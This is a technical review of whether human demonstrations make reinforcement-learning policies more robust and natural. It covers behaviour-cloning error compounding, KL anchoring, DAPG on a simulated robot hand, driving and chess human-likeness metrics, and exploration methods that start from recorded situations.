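# Whether human demonstrations make reinforcement learning policies more robust and natural

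## The claim, three explanations of it, and how it is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, such as a physics simulator, a board game or a simulated street, and receives a number, called the reward, that reflects how well it is doing. A training algorithm then adjusts the program's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, so that later attempts collect more reward. The policy is usually a neural network, and in most cases it gives every available action a probability instead of picking one.

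The simplest reward is sparse, giving the policy a point when the nail is fully in the board and nothing before that. It specifies the goal exactly, but an untrained policy acts more or less at random, and a robot hand moving at random will almost never pick up a hammer and drive a nail. The reward stays at zero, so the algorithm has nothing to learn from. The search for situations that give reward is called exploration. A shaped reward makes exploration easier by adding hand-written terms for intermediate steps, such as moving the palm towards the hammer. Writing those terms takes skill and patience, and training can produce any movements that satisfy them, including bizarre-looking ones.

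Another approach is to train with human demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a person took in them. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (Mu and Su, 2023) surveys ways to do this. An engineer can train the policy to imitate the demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts, add them to the stored experience the policy learns from, start practice attempts from situations in them, derive a reward from them, or penalise the policy for straying from them.

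The idea that demonstrations do more than speed up learning goes back at least to Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, 2017). They reported that simulated robot hands trained with a small number of demonstrations showed "very natural movements" and were "substantially more robust" than hands trained on a shaped reward alone.

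### Copying, and why its errors compound

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which uses no reward. It trains the policy by supervised learning to give high probability to the action the person took in each recorded situation.

A cloned policy's errors can compound when it acts on its own. Suppose a cloned driver drifts half a metre towards the kerb. Careful human drivers seldom do this, so the recordings hold few examples of how to recover, and the next action is likely to be worse than the last. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If the policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, and each step costs at most 1, the extra cost over T steps can reach T²ε, because the first error can occur at any of the T steps and can spoil up to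 T steps after it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 100, the maximum cost of the whole episode. If errors did not compound, the expected extra cost would be 1.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty. The shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task if training uses the logarithmic loss, the same policy applies at every step, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Errors can grow much faster when actions are continuous, as in the joints of a robot. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally damps disturbances. They propose remedies including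 policies that commit to several actions at a time, policies with richer randomness, and demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations.

Reinforcement learning addresses the problem by letting the policy practise in the situations its own actions produce. So if a policy trained on both demonstrations and reward copes better than one trained only to imitate demonstrations, the improvement may come from the practice rather than the demonstrations.

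### How far a policy has moved from human behaviour

Several methods hold a policy close to human behaviour throughout training. They first clone human data into an anchor policy, freeze it, and then charge the policy in training for differing from it. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of action probabilities P and Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) ), summed over the actions a.

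For example, a car approaching a junction can brake or drive on. The anchor brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. The policy in training does each with probability 0.5. With the anchor as P, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero if both gave each action the same probability.

Swapping the two gives 0.51, so the order matters, especially for extreme policies. If a policy always brakes, the divergence is infinite with the anchor first but only 0.11 with the policy first. Putting the anchor first penalizes a policy for dropping something people sometimes do, whereas the reverse order penalizes it for doing what people never do. With the policy first, the best compromise between reward and divergence is the anchor with its probabilities reweighted towards higher-reward actions.

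A KL penalty multiplies the divergence by a weight, often written λ, and adds the result to the training loss. Experimenters can set λ to control how much human behaviour constrains the policy, from reward-only training at λ = 0 to a copy of the anchor at very large λ.

### Three explanations

Rajeswaran and colleagues attributed their result to human priors in the demonstrations, which "bias the learning towards more robust strategies". People have handled tools all their lives, and a grip that works for a person tends to work with a heavier hammer or a slightly different handle. The prior explanation is that the demonstrations contain information about good strategies that the reward does not. If so, the gain should depend on the demonstrations being both human and good. If they were replaced with recordings of a machine that succeeds just as often but in an odd way, the policy may learn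 as fast, but it should lose the robustness and the natural look.

On the exploration explanation, demonstrations only help the agent reach the rewarding part of a task sooner. In Mu and Su's example of a backflip, an agent that starts every attempt standing must master the take-off before it experiences the landing, whereas an agent that sometimes starts in mid-air, at a moment taken from a recording, experiences the later phases from the start. A scripted planner could supply these starting points as well as a person could. The link to robustness is indirect. A learner that struggles to find any success may settle on the first clumsy solution that works, while one that succeeds early has most of its training left to refine its solution. If this explanation is right, the advantage of demonstrations should shrink once the reward-only learner gets a denser reward, more experience or better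 starting states.

A third possibility is that the reward permits too many solutions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that a car rewarded for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Human data excludes most of these solutions, and the remaining ones look ordinary. If the data helps only by ruling out solutions, another sensible constraint, such as a penalty on energy use or jerky movement, might work as well. This narrowing explanation predicts that the gain will rise and fall with the strength of the constraint, and that performance will suffer where the best solution lies outside human behaviour.

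All three explanations can apply to a single intervention. For example, a policy that starts as a clone of human behavior inherits human strategies, begins near the reward, and searches a smaller region. Comparing it with a policy trained from scratch can show that cloning helped, but not which of these effects was responsible. Experiments can distinguish the effects better by replacing the human recordings with machine-made ones, giving the reward-only learner an easier start, varying λ, or replacing the human constraint with a different one.

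Robustness and human-likeness also need not have the same cause. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that their driving policies are human-like because their action probabilities stay near the anchor's, and robust because they encountered a far wider range of situations in training than a policy that only imitates. This wider experience explains an advantage in robustness over imitation, but not over the same training without the anchor, which included just as much simulated experience.

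### Measures of robustness

Robustness is how well performance holds under conditions that training did not include, so every measure of it depends on which conditions the experimenter picks. Robot experiments usually change the physics. Rajeswaran and colleagues took robot-hand policies that had learned to carry a particular object to a target, varied the object's mass and size, and measured how often the policies still succeeded. This test doesn't show how well the policies would handle slippery surfaces or a weak motor. It also stops measuring robustness in this sense if training already varies mass and size, because those conditions are no longer new to the policy.

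In driving and games, robustness tests change the other agents that a policy interacts with. A policy trained by self-play, against copies of itself, can learn habits that work only with those copies. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore test each policy with three kinds of partner: its own copies, recorded human drivers replayed in the simulator, and rule-based cars that keep a safe gap to the car in front. The rule-based cars react to traffic but are not human. Because the replayed human drivers can't react, they will hit the tested car from behind if it brakes where the original car did not, so the study separately counts the collisions that the tested car caused.

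Results can change a good deal with the other agents in the test. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly against replayed humans had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3% when tested with replayed humans and 0.8 to 1.2% when tested with copies of themselves. A low collision rate with one population is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low with another.

In an adversarial test, the experimenter looks for the worst case by freezing the policy and training an opponent to make it fail. This method is well suited to finding rare, exploitable weaknesses that can remain even when average performance is excellent. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none, because a longer search or a better attacker might have succeeded. The attack may also rely on situations that would never arise by accident, so adversarial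 robustness and tolerance of a heavier object are separate properties that need separate evidence.

### Measures of human-likeness

Rajeswaran and colleagues thought that the quality of movement was hard to quantify and relied on pictures and video. Later researchers have tried to quantify it, but their metrics measure different things.

For movement, the most direct approach is to compare the agent's path with a recorded one. Dynamic time warping does this in a way that tolerates differences in timing. It matches the moments of two sequences in order, allowing one moment to match several in the other sequence, and finds the matching with the smallest total distance. The sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 have a warped distance of zero, since the second differs only by a pause at the start. This tolerance is useful when people work at different speeds, but it can hide an inhuman pace.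 In the driving study, cars trained by self-play without human data deviated from the recorded humans by 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and 2.4 metres across it, mostly because they drove too fast.

The Wasserstein distance compares the situations an agent visits with those a person visits, regardless of order. If each set were a heap of sand, the distance would be the least work needed to turn one heap into the other. An agent that visited all the right situations in the wrong order would therefore get a perfect score.

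In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply both measures to simulated hands, once to the situations visited and once to the actions taken. They rescale each result so that 1 matches the typical distance between two human recordings and 0 matches an agent acting at random. A policy trained on reward alone can score well below zero. The human baseline consists of only two or three recordings per task, since only a tenth of the 25 recordings are held back for testing.

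Chess offers far more data. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the Maia model, treated matching human moves as a goal distinct from playing well. The standard measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions from real games in which a model predicts the move the human played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reaches 57.1% on 884,049 positions, against a previous best of 55.9%. The test excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and all moves after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds.

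*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) notes that even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, so no model can score perfectly. The measure also favors models that are more consistent than the players. If players choose move A 60% of the time and move B 40%, a model that always predicts A scores 60%, while one that varies exactly as the players do scores 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

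*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) found a gap of this kind when adapting a move-prediction model to 16 champions. Adding a short look-ahead search cut the model's average accuracy from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought its overall pattern of moves closer to the champions', with the Jensen–Shannon divergence falling from 0.141 to 0.101. This variant of KL divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which makes it symmetric and keeps it between 0 and 1. The improvement is at best suggestive, because the researchers compared moves on a coarse grid and concede that search may just have smoothed the distribution.

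The common measure for driving is the realism score of the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition built on recorded traffic. In the procedure that *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes, the model under test generates 32 possible futures for each scene. The scorer turns these into histograms for nine features, including speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road, and finds how probable the recorded driver's behaviour was under each histogram. A weighted average of the results gives a score between 0 and 1. Collisions and road departures count double in the version that *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) sets out.

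Most of that range goes unused. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, a traffic simulator that runs on hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition. Strong learned models from the same year scored around 0.76, so a difference of a few hundredths is substantial.

The score can also fall when a model drives more safely. In one scene, sensor noise made the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* reports that a model trained by imitation left the road in 6.7% of its futures there and scored 0.700. Reinforcement learning cut the departures to 0.5%, but the score fell to 0.550. The same study estimates that such cases make up about 6% of scenes, so a drop in realism after reinforcement learning may partly reflect errors in the recordings.

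Using human judges avoids having to choose which features to measure. In Guo and colleagues' Turing-style test, 19 people each saw two videos, one of a human demonstration and one of an agent, and picked the one they thought was human. An agent indistinguishable from a person would fool them half the time on average. In a separate ranking test, the judges chose the more human-like of two videos that might both show agents. Each agent received only 19 judgements per task, so an indistinguishable one could easily score anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

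A result near 50% can also mean that the task gave judges few cues. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) reports that its 22 judges often found no reliable cue when a hand turned a pen between its fingers. Judges may also respond to something that a similarity measure leaves out. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), training a language model to match the content of a real user's replies did not make its replies harder for a language model judge to tell from the user's.

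### Good on one measure, bad on another

The measures clearly disagree in a study by Cornelisse and colleagues. They compared SMART, a model trained to imitate 52 days of recorded driving, with two self-play policies, one of which was kept close to an anchor policy cloned from 30 minutes of human data. The task score is the share of scenes in which the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road. They measured both this score and the at-fault collision rate in traffic that replays recorded human driving.

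| Policy | Realism score | At-fault collisions | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART, imitation | 0.755 | 1.6% | 0.654 |
| Self-play with human anchor | 0.725 | 0.7% | 0.968 |
| Self-play without human data | 0.680 | 2.1% | 0.967 |

SMART is the most human-like by the Waymo score, but it causes more than twice as many collisions as the anchored policy and completes far fewer scenes. Self-play without human data completes as many scenes as the anchored policy, but it is the least human-like of the three and causes the most collisions.

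## A simulated hand trained with 25 demonstrations per task

Rajeswaran and colleagues based their claims about robustness and natural movement on tests of an algorithm, Demo Augmented Policy Gradient (DAPG), on a simulated robot hand. The hand is modeled on a real design, ADROIT, and has 24 joints, with four in each of the first, middle and ring fingers, five each in the thumb and little finger, and two in the wrist. At each step the policy receives the joint angles and the positions of the object and the target, but no touch data, and it outputs a desired position for every joint.

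The hand was given four tasks. In the relocation task, it picks up a ball and carries it to a target. In the pen task, the base of the hand stays still while the fingers turn a pen to a required orientation. In the door task, the hand has to undo a stiff latch before it can pull the door open, and nothing in the reward indicates that the latch comes first. In the hammer task, it picks up a hammer and drives a nail into a board against up to 15 newtons of friction. The positions of the ball, door and nail change between attempts, as do the targets for the ball and the pen.

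A person wearing a virtual-reality headset and a sensor glove demonstrated the tasks inside the simulator, which recorded the exact state of the hand and the action at every step. The researchers kept 25 successful recordings per task. They also added a random disturbance of up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) to the joint commands at each step, so the recordings show how to continue after a small error, which ordinary recordings of careful people seldom do.

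Only three of the four tasks have human demonstrations. People found it very hard to turn a pen between the fingers without feeling it, so for the pen task the researchers used recordings of a policy they had already trained by reinforcement learning on a shaped reward.

### Cloning first, then a fading pull towards the recordings

Training starts with behaviour cloning, which teaches the policy to imitate the demonstrations. The policy draws each joint command from a bell curve. Rajeswaran and colleagues set the initial width of each curve from the spread of the demonstrated actions, so at first the policy experiments little with commands that the demonstrator hardly varied.

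The cloned policies usually failed when they acted on their own. In the hammer task, they often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail.

Reinforcement learning then takes over. In each iteration, the current policy makes 200 attempts of two seconds each. The algorithm estimates the advantage A(s, a) of every action a that the policy took in a situation s, meaning how much more reward it brings than the policy's average from that situation. The basic policy gradient is

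g = Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) · A(s, a), summed over the policy's own attempts.

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and ∇ ln π(a|s) is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises this probability fastest. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. DAPG uses the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how much it changes the policy's action probabilities rather than the network's parameters.

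DAPG adds a second sum, over the demonstrations:

g_aug = Σ ∇ ln π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ ∇ ln π(a*|s*) · w

w = λ0 · λ1^k · max A

The pairs (s*, a*) are the recorded situations and actions, k counts the iterations, and max A is the largest advantage in the policy's latest attempts. Apart from the weight w, the second sum is the gradient of behaviour cloning. Ideally each demonstrated action would be weighted by its own advantage, but estimating that would take extra attempts from the recorded situations, so the researchers gave all the demonstrated actions the same weight. They set λ0 to 0.1 and λ1 to 0.95, so at the start every demonstrated action is weighted as if its advantage were a tenth of the largest in the policy's latest attempts.

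The added term matters most for the later stages of a task. A policy that can't yet hold a hammer can make little use of recordings of how to hit a nail, and by the time it learns to hold one, it may have lost what cloning taught it about the swing. The added term keeps that part of the recordings available. But starting from a cloned policy can be enough without it. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) reports high success rates on all its simulated tasks both with DAPG and with cloning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning.

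With λ1 at 0.95, the factor in front of max A shrinks by 5% per iteration and halves about every 14 iterations. When the relocation policy reaches 90% success at iteration 52, the factor is at about 7% of its initial value, and w is about 0.7% of the largest advantage. The factor is at 6% of its initial value when the hammer policy reaches 90% success, 12% for the door and 21% for the pen. w may not shrink by exactly these amounts, because max A also changes during training.

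This makes DAPG quite different from a KL penalty with a fixed weight, which keeps a policy near human behaviour throughout training. If a finished DAPG policy still moves like a person, it is probably because the policy started near human behaviour and improved in small steps, without finding much reward elsewhere.

Fading out the demonstration term seems to help. In *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried a close variant of DAPG on the relocation task and got considerably better performance when the term faded to zero. They suggest that demonstrations help with early exploration but start to hurt once the policy begins to outperform them.

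### Training times

Rajeswaran and colleagues measured training in robot-hours, the time the simulated hand spends practising. An iteration of 200 two-second attempts takes 400 seconds, so 52 iterations take just under six hours. The table gives the robot-hours each method needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | Reward-only, shaped reward | Reward-only, sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
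| Relocation | 5.77 | 98 | never |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Door | 4.67 | 16.2 | never |
| Pen | 3.33 | 96 | 322 |

Compared with reward-only training on a shaped reward, DAPG was about 17 times as fast on relocation, 8 times on the hammer, 3.5 times on the door and 29 times on the pen. The paper says the speed-up on relocation was almost 30-fold, but in its own table only the pen is close to that figure. The pen demonstrations came from a trained policy rather than a person, and the 3.33 hours reported for that task exclude the policy's training time. The paper also says DAPG takes under five hours, which is true for the door and the pen but not for relocation or the hammer.

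In three of the tasks, a policy that started from random movements and had only the sparse reward never succeeded. In the pen task, random finger movements do sometimes turn the pen correctly, and reward-only training eventually worked. The pen is therefore the only task in the table that allows a like-for-like comparison, with both methods succeeding on the sparse reward. DAPG needed about a hundredth of the practice. Its pen demonstrations came from another policy, and they contained no human knowledge beyond what had gone into that policy's reward. For speed, at least, this fits the exploration explanation well. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 follow-up by members of the same group, also credits DAPG's faster learning to better exploration.

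The researchers also compared DAPG with DDPGfD, an earlier method that adds demonstrations to a store of past experience and learns from the mixture. DAPG mastered all four tasks before DDPGfD showed any progress. But DDPG, the algorithm DDPGfD builds on, had also failed to learn the tasks from a shaped reward without demonstrations, despite considerable tuning. The gap probably reflects DDPG's trouble with a 24-joint hand more than any difference in how well the two methods use demonstrations.

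### The evidence for robustness and naturalness

To test robustness, the researchers trained two relocation policies on a ball of fixed mass and size, one using DAPG with a sparse reward and the other using reward-only training with a shaped reward. They then plotted how often each policy succeeded with balls of masses from 0.2 to 1.4 and sizes from 0.02 to 0.05, in the simulator's units. The reward-only policy had adapted too closely to its training ball and performed poorly with others. The DAPG policy worked over a much wider range of masses and sizes.

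They then repeated the training with balls of many masses and sizes. Reward-only training could not produce a robust policy in roughly the time it takes to learn the task with a single ball. DAPG could, and its policy was even more robust than the one trained on a single ball. This second comparison is weaker evidence about robustness, since training had already covered the test conditions. Running out of time also shows that reward-only training is slow, not that the policy it eventually finds would be fragile.

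The pictures offered as evidence about natural movement include stills of the reward-only policies, which show the hand picking up the ball with a "socially unacceptable" finger position, gripping the hammer oddly and using its wrist strangely to unlatch the door. The researchers reported no measure of how far the movements differed from recorded human movement and no ratings by independent judges, though the differences may well be obvious to anyone who watches the video. Radosavovic and colleagues later reran all four tasks and also found reward-only policies less realistic than DAPG's, again based on selected episodes.

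According to Rajeswaran and colleagues, the shaped reward for the hammer task penalized fast joint movement, yet the policy still held the hammer strangely. This mild preference for slow movement evidently wasn't enough to produce a human grip, though a stronger or better-chosen constraint might have been.

### Are human strategies intrinsically robust?

Rajeswaran and colleagues thought the robustness was likely due to "the intrinsic robustness of the human strategies". This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because the two policies differed in their rewards as well as their use of demonstrations.

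The shaped reward for relocation gives the policy credit for keeping its palm near the ball and, once the ball is off the table, for bringing its palm near the target. These terms help early in training, but they still apply after the policy has learned to grasp, and they may favour a quick, loose grip over a secure one. The researchers partly attributed the reward-only policies' brittleness to the difficulty of expressing human know-how as a mathematical formula. Training DAPG on the shaped reward would have shown how much of the brittleness came from that reward.

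The reward-only learner also practised for longer, needing 880 iterations to reach 90% success on relocation, while DAPG needed 52. Practising 17 times as long with one ball gives a policy far more opportunity to adapt to that ball's exact mass and size. Training the DAPG policy for 880 iterations and repeating the test would test this explanation. The disturbances added during recording could also have helped, since they taught the cloned policy to act from slightly wrong positions, whatever strategy the demonstrator was using.

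The robustness test covered only relocation, which may be unusually favourable to demonstrations. When Radosavovic and colleagues reran the tasks, demonstrations made the biggest difference on relocation, which they consider the hardest of the four to explore. Reward-only training did surprisingly well on the hammer. A large robustness gain on relocation is therefore weak evidence for a similar gain on the hammer or the door.

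The pen task can't support a claim about human strategies because its demonstrations came from a machine, but it could have provided a useful control. Reward-only training eventually succeeds on this task with the sparse reward, so the researchers could have trained policies with and without demonstrations on that same reward, then tested them with pens of different weights and lengths. If the DAPG policy had been more robust, human strategies could not have been the reason.

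For relocation, comparing different demonstrators would best separate the prior and exploration explanations. The researchers had a reward-only policy that could move the ball reliably after 98 hours of practice, and they could have run DAPG on 25 of its recorded successes. If the new policy were as brittle as its demonstrator, that would be good evidence that the human recordings contained better strategies. If it were robust, the benefit would more likely come from an easier start.

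Other comparisons would isolate the remaining differences. Starting some of a reward-only learner's attempts with its open hand already over the ball would make success easier to find without showing the learner how a person grips. Adding a penalty on jerky movement to reward-only training would test the narrowing explanation. The researchers also trained policies that started from a clone and then used the ordinary policy gradient, without the demonstration term. They plotted how fast these policies learned but did not report how robust they were, so it is unclear whether starting from a clone would have been enough on its own.

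None of this would require new recordings of people, because the project's code page, *hand_dapg*, offers the human demonstrations and trained policies for download and links to the simulated tasks and the learning algorithm.

### Later tests with new objects and a real hand

Later studies removed some of these doubts. *DexMV* (2021) used the same simulated hand but took its demonstrations from videos of people, converting their hand movements into robot movements. It compared DAPG with reward-only training under the same algorithm settings. It describes a single reward for relocation, based on the distances between hand, object and target, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between sparse and shaped rewards.

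DAPG still outperformed reward-only training. It succeeded in every test with a tomato can, a clamp and a mug, and in 93% of tests with a mustard bottle, while reward-only training succeeded in 67%, 51%, 49% and 6%, respectively. Neither method learned to move a sugar box, which is tall, thin and hard to pick up once it falls over. The policies trained with demonstrations also did much better on unfamiliar cans, bottles, mugs and cameras.

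The result for unfamiliar objects is hard to interpret as a test of robustness because the reward-only policies were already worse on the familiar ones. On the tomato can, they averaged 67% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give. A policy that never learned to lift a can will also fail with a new can. In a pouring task, DAPG did only slightly worse with unfamiliar mugs, getting 23.3% of the particles into the container compared with 27.2% with the training mug. But the reward-only policies poured almost nothing in either case, so there is no working policy to compare it with.

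Qin, Su and Wang (2022) came closest to a replication on real hardware in *From One Hand to Multiple Hands*. They recorded people's hand movements with an iPad camera, trained policies in simulation with DAPG and with reward-only training, and transferred them to a real four-fingered hand on a robot arm. Both methods used the same algorithm settings and varied friction, density and the strength of the joint control during training. Every result combines three training runs and nine starting positions.

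| Real-world test | DAPG | Reward-only |
|---|---|---|
| Moving familiar objects | 77.7% | 22.2% |
| Moving new objects | 66.6% | 18.5% |
| Turning a mug upright | 44.4% | 3.6% |

These differences are large, but they were much smaller in simulation. With a simulated version of the hand that floated freely without an arm, DAPG turned the mug in 51.3% of attempts and reward-only training in 33.7%. The set-ups are not identical, but the comparison suggests that reward-only training produced solutions that worked in the simulator but failed outside it, which is better evidence of fragility than a low score alone.

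New objects reduced both methods' success about equally. DAPG succeeded in 21 of 27 attempts with familiar objects and 18 of 27 with new ones, while reward-only training succeeded in 6 and 5. Demonstrations gave an advantage in the move from simulation to reality, with no sign that this advantage grew when the objects changed.

Qin and colleagues also argue that reward-only training exploits inaccuracies in the simulated physics. Their reward-only policy tended to pinch objects between two fingers, and the objects slipped out of the real hand. The DAPG policy used all four fingers. To turn the mug, the reward-only policy gave it a quick push, whereas the DAPG policy put a finger inside and rotated the wrist. In a door task they ran only in simulation, the reward-only policy scored slightly higher than DAPG, 69.3% to 64.7%, by pressing hard on the handle and dragging the door open by friction.

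This supports the idea that demonstrations lead to more secure strategies. Varying the friction during training did not rule out the two-finger pinch, but 50 recordings per task did. It does not show that the recordings had to be human, since a machine demonstrator that used four fingers, or a reward for more points of contact, might have worked just as well.

To find out which part of a demonstration matters, Radosavovic and colleagues discarded the recorded actions and kept only the sequence of situations. A second network, trained on the hand's own practice, estimated which action would lead from each situation to the next. The resulting policies did almost as well as DAPG on all four tasks. They did better than DAPG when the learner's hand was 16 or 32 times heavier than the demonstrator's, lacked two or three fingers, or had to move a cube or a banana instead of a ball. These policies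 trained under the changed conditions, so the experiment measures how well the recordings transfer, not how robust a finished policy is. The results suggest that where the hand goes matters more than the exact commands that take it there. They don't decide between the prior and exploration explanations, because the recorded situations include the finger positions and therefore the human grip.

Other results limit both of the original claims. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) used the original glove recordings to train a DAPG relocation policy in a small part of the workspace. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time there but only 69% of the time across the full workspace. Evidently, a policy that can handle a heavier ball may still fail when the ball is in a new place.

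Training with demonstrations does not guarantee human-like movement. *QuasiSim* (2024), which proposes a rival method, tested the DAPG approach from *DexMV* on reproducing recorded manipulations. The object partly followed its intended path, but the hand's movements differed significantly from the human demonstration. Matching a recording is a stricter test than looking natural, since a person could also move the object in a different way.

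*PiHand* (Berndt, Xie and colleagues, 2026) first trained policies to reproduce recordings of people handling objects, then compressed these policies into a prior, a learned set of hand movements from which a new policy can choose. It compared this prior with one built from human hand movement without objects, and with training that used no prior. When policies had to move unfamiliar objects along unfamiliar paths, those with the hand-and-object prior had success rates 14.0 and 16.9 percentage points higher than competing methods on two collections of recordings. They also learned faster than policies with the hand-only prior or no prior, and followed the intended paths more accurately and robustly. Both priors came from people, so human origin alone can't explain why one worked better.

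## Demonstrations as help with exploration

DAPG's demonstrations gave the simulated hand both a route to the reward and a human way of handling objects, so we can't tell from its results which of these made the policies more robust. Other experiments come closer to separating the two. Some show the learner situations that people reached without teaching it what they did there. Others use a machine instead of a human demonstrator, or train the learner on reward alone with so much practice that it might not need help exploring.

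Learners need help because the chance that random exploration succeeds falls very quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose a task gives a reward only after ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time and no reward for partial progress. A policy that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/4)^10, or about once in a million attempts. With fifteen choices, it succeeds about once in a billion.

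Now suppose that a recording of one success lets the learner start just before the last choice. It will succeed about once in four attempts. When it has learned that choice, it can start one choice earlier, and again it needs about four attempts. If one success is enough to learn each choice, the learner masters the whole task in about 40 attempts. Real learners need many more successes than that, but each extra choice adds to the number of attempts instead of multiplying it.

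### Starting from recorded situations

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) applied this idea to an Atari game notorious for its sparse rewards. To earn the first reward, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

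The researchers recorded a single game of about 15 minutes, and their agent began practising near its end. Whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched or beat the recorded score for the rest of the game, the algorithm moved the starting point earlier, until the agent was playing from the beginning. Before each attempt, the network processed a short stretch of the recording to fill its memory, but the training updates excluded that stretch. The agent therefore learned only from the results of its own actions.

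The agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration and 41,098 for the best earlier method in the researchers' comparison, which had learned from YouTube videos of the game. It collected more diamonds than the demonstrator and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature the researchers hadn't known about. The researchers were novices who recorded the demonstration using a tool to rewind the game and correct their mistakes, and expert players score more than ten times as much. The recording was useful even though its strategy was far from the best, which favours the explanation that demonstrations help with exploration over the explanation that they supply a prior.

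The finished policy was fragile. Its average score fell to 10,000 when Salimans and Chen made it repeat its previous action with 25% probability at every frame, and to 8,400 when it took a random action with 1% probability at each step. They noticed that such disturbances also hurt human players, though less. Even the reduced scores were higher than any the researchers knew of for other policies under similar disturbances, and there was no equally skilled policy trained on reward alone to compare with. Still, the demonstration had solved the exploration problem without giving the agent much ability to recover from mistakes. One likely reason is that all its starting points lay along a single route through a game with no randomness of its own.

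Starting points can also make a policy more robust if they are varied enough. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train an agent alongside a simulated human partner in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Once such an agent finds a routine that works, it has little incentive to visit other situations, and it may later fail in an unfamiliar one, such as when someone has left a few plates on the counter. To address this, the researchers started each practice game from a situation sampled from games between two people, a method they call diverse starts. They had about 30 of these human games for each of four kitchen layouts.

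The robustness tests were modeled on unit tests from software engineering. Each test put the agent in a situation where the right response was obvious, such as finding a finished soup on a counter or playing with a partner who had stopped moving, and was run 50 times. Training from diverse starts raised the scores for almost every combination of test category and training partner. But the average reward in ordinary games with 20 unfamiliar simulated partners stayed about the same or fell, depending on which kind of partner the agent had trained with. The agents were still not robust, since none scored above 65% on the tests.

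This result goes against the narrowing explanation, because the human data widened the range of situations in which the agent practised and ruled out no solutions. The result is also hard to attribute to good human strategies. Policies cloned from people's games passed only 21% of the tests involving unusual kitchen situations, while a hand-written planning agent with settings fitted to human play passed 81%. Copying people's actions was not enough to make a policy robust, and practising in situations people had reached helped more.

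The starting situations may not have to come from people. Agents trained with the planning agent handled unusual kitchens better than agents trained with a cloned partner, but this advantage disappeared when training used diverse starts. Knott and colleagues suspect that the planning agent had already exposed its partner to some of the same situations as the diverse starts. A direct test would start practice games from random kitchen arrangements, or from situations that other trained agents had reached, and compare the results with those from human starting points.

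### Letting a guide policy act first

Both of these methods need a simulator that can jump to any recorded situation, which is impossible with a real robot. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by having a fixed guide policy act for the first part of each attempt. The guide leads the learning policy to useful situations, and the learning policy then takes over. At first the guide does nearly everything, but the learning policy takes over earlier as it improves, until it performs the whole task alone. The guide can be cloned from human data, trained by earlier reinforcement learning or scripted by hand. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the method as, in effect, replacing the task's usual starting situations with easier ones.

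Uchendu and colleagues also worked out how good the guide needs to be. They compare how often it reaches each situation with how often the best possible policy does:

d_best(s, h) / d_guide(s, h) ≤ C, for every situation s and every step h.

Here d(s, h) is the probability that a policy is in situation s at step h. If the best policy is in some situation half the time at step 20 and the guide is there 5% of the time, C must be at least 10. The condition does not limit how badly the guide acts once it arrives. A guide that always reaches the door handle and then pushes the wrong way could satisfy the condition if it also reaches the later situations often enough.

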